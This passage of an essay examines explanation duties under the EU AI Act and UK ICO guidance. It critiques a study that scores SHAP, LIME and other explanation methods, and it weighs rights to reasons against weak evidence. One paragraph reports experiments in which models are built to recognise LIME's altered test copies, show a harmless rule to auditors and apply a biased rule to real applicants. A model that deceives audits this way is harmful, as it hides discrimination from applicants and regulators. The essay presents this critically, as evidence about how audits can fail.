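where 𝓡ᵣ is the set of property groups that the article requires (faithfulness, robustness and, for some articles, complexity), *s* is a required property within a group, and the marks are divided by 5. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement.

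For Article 86, an explanation should list only features that influenced the output, omit none that did, stay stable when the input changes slightly, be hard to manipulate (a partial requirement), and be short. SHAP is rated 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. The table shows six of the methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP builds rules using SHAP scores, CEM looks for the smallest set of features that must be present or absent, and DiCE generates varied counterfactuals.

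| Method | Lists only real influences | Misses none | Stable | Hard to manipulate | Short | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76). The researchers suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and adding simpler rules or counterfactuals for readers who need something shorter. But a counterfactual can't serve as a shorter version of SHAP, because it shows what change to the input would alter the output, not how much each feature contributed to it.

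The decimals make the scores look more precise than they are. ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, proposed the first marks. The researchers then reviewed the literature and changed every one, so the final marks are their own judgements, although ChatGPT's may still have influenced them. They settled disagreements by rereading the literature together and do not report how often they disagreed. They say the marks are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study.

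The researchers tested the rankings by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings did not change. They did not vary the marks, which are more doubtful than the weights. DiCE gets 1 for stability because its search starts at random and can return a different answer each time. For a model as simple as the lender's points formula, a program could calculate the nearest counterfactual exactly. If that raised the stability mark to 4, counterfactuals would tie with SHAP at 0.80.

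SHAP's two marks of 5 are just as open to dispute. Sovrano and colleagues give them to exact SHAP values and note that approximations may be less faithful. But even when exact, the observational version of SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses, which is a false positive by the study's definition. If both marks were 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, behind Anchors. For the technical documentation, lowering just one mark from 5 to 4 would tie SHAP with RuleSHAP.

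The formula also does not measure whether an applicant can use the explanation to contest the decision, which is the purpose of Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately exclude how explanations are presented because, they argue, the law usually concerns content and reasonable clarity. They plan to test in real cases whether the scores correspond to what the law requires.

The most dependable part of the study is a filter that a company could apply today. Before scoring, the researchers excluded methods that explain the wrong thing for a given article. LIME describes single outputs, so it can't supply the general documentation that Article 11 requires, and a graph of average effects across all applicants can't explain one refusal.

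### How guidance outruns its evidence

An organisation with an open-ended legal duty and a deadline may install whatever tool is easiest. Moshkovitz and colleagues found this habit among practitioners in general, but very few of their respondents wanted explanations for regulatory compliance, so this is more a concern than a documented problem for legal duties. Researchers at Wells Fargo developed a procedure that uses Shapley values to select the reasons given in a legal notice, but it took considerable work to design, so it is hardly an example of choosing the easiest tool.

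Phillips and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers built models to deceive explanation methods such as LIME. The altered copies of a case that LIME tests often look unlike real cases, so a dishonest developer can write a model that recognises the copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real applicants. LIME then reports the harmless rule. The experiments show that this deception is possible, but they don't show that any lender has tried it. Lenders would have a reason to try it if a regulator accepted LIME's output as sufficient proof of compliance.

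A checklist item can also become a substitute for the quality it was meant to encourage. A team could truthfully tick the ICO's item on including counterfactual tools even if its counterfactuals required applicants to become younger. The scores in the AI Act study carry a similar risk. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance, but they also write that a score can be read as a percentage of "regulatory alignment". A vendor could easily advertise SHAP's score of 0.80 as "80% compliant".

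This misuse is mostly a fear so far, but there is evidence that organisations misjudge their own practice. Arnold & Porter summarise ICO research on recruitment, which found that many employers were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that several either did not know this or did not acknowledge it. An employer that did not know could fill in a checklist honestly and still get it wrong. The research covered human involvement, not the quality of explanations, which is harder to judge.

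It is better documented that provisional advice is used as an audit criterion. In June 2019, when the ICO and the Turing Institute had published only an interim report on explaining AI decisions, Hubbard (2019) wrote in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* that the resulting guidance would inform how the ICO assesses organisations in its AI audits. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter told businesses to review their data protection assessments against the ICO's draft guidance, whose wording could still change.

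That is sensible legal advice, because breaches can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the draft is the best available sign of what the regulator will expect. But if many companies follow the draft, it becomes common practice before it is final, and a later auditor may treat common practice as the standard. Both examples show how a recommendation can gain force without new evidence, though neither shows the ICO punishing anyone for departing from a draft. A guideline panel using GRADE would have to record that it was making a strong recommendation on weak evidence, whereas here a recommendation can gain that force without anyone having to decide that it should.

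### Rights to reasons and the cost of waiting

Defenders of these laws can reply that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether explanations improve decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the new British rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 86 likewise exists so that people can use their other rights, such as contesting a decision. On this view, a bank owes a reason to a person it refuses, just as a court owes one to a defendant, even if a study found that decisions were equally accurate without reasons.

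This reply seems right, and it defeats the objection that explanations add almost nothing to accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis, because a right of this kind would hold even if the true effect were zero. But the reply supports a duty to give reasons more than it supports any tool for producing them, since a false reason can misdirect an appeal. The right therefore still depends on evidence that the explanation is faithful and that applicants can use it.

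Phillips and colleagues open with a story about one author's father, who had cancer. His doctor went through the options with him and answered his questions, so he felt like a partner in the treatment and came to trust it. Many people would want that respect even if it made no difference to the outcome. But the doctor's bedside manner also won him over, and a persuasive manner can accompany bad advice as well as good. Software can imitate that manner without giving the real reasons.

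Defenders can also say that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. Phillips and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, yet the law has long accepted reasons from loan officers and judges. It would be strange to forbid a bank from using software-generated explanations until they were perfect. The comparison doesn't excuse weak tests, though, because a bank can rerun its software with one fact changed and see what happens, but can't do the same with a loan officer's past decision.

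Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. In May 2026 the ICO argued in its *ADM impact assessment* that organisations' uncertainty about the rules creates a risk of inconsistent practice and unfair outcomes. Only 1% of British businesses reported making automated decisions in 2024, but 10% of large ones did, and public bodies already use such systems to check welfare claims and detect fraud. The 1% may be too low, since some employers in the recruitment research did not recognise their own automated decisions. The ICO also reports that 91% of adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that explanations would address the worry, because people who want a human involved may not be satisfied with a list of features.

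The EU has chosen to wait, at least in part. According to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, it moved the deadlines so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities would be in place before enforcement began. This should spare companies from guessing what the law requires, but the standards will not necessarily rest on better evidence, because a committee can agree on one without running any experiments on applicants. A bank that refuses 3,000 applicants a year will refuse 4,000 in the sixteen months between the old and new deadlines. Other laws may entitle those applicants to some information, but the bank's software supplier will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on how to interpret the scores behind the refusals.
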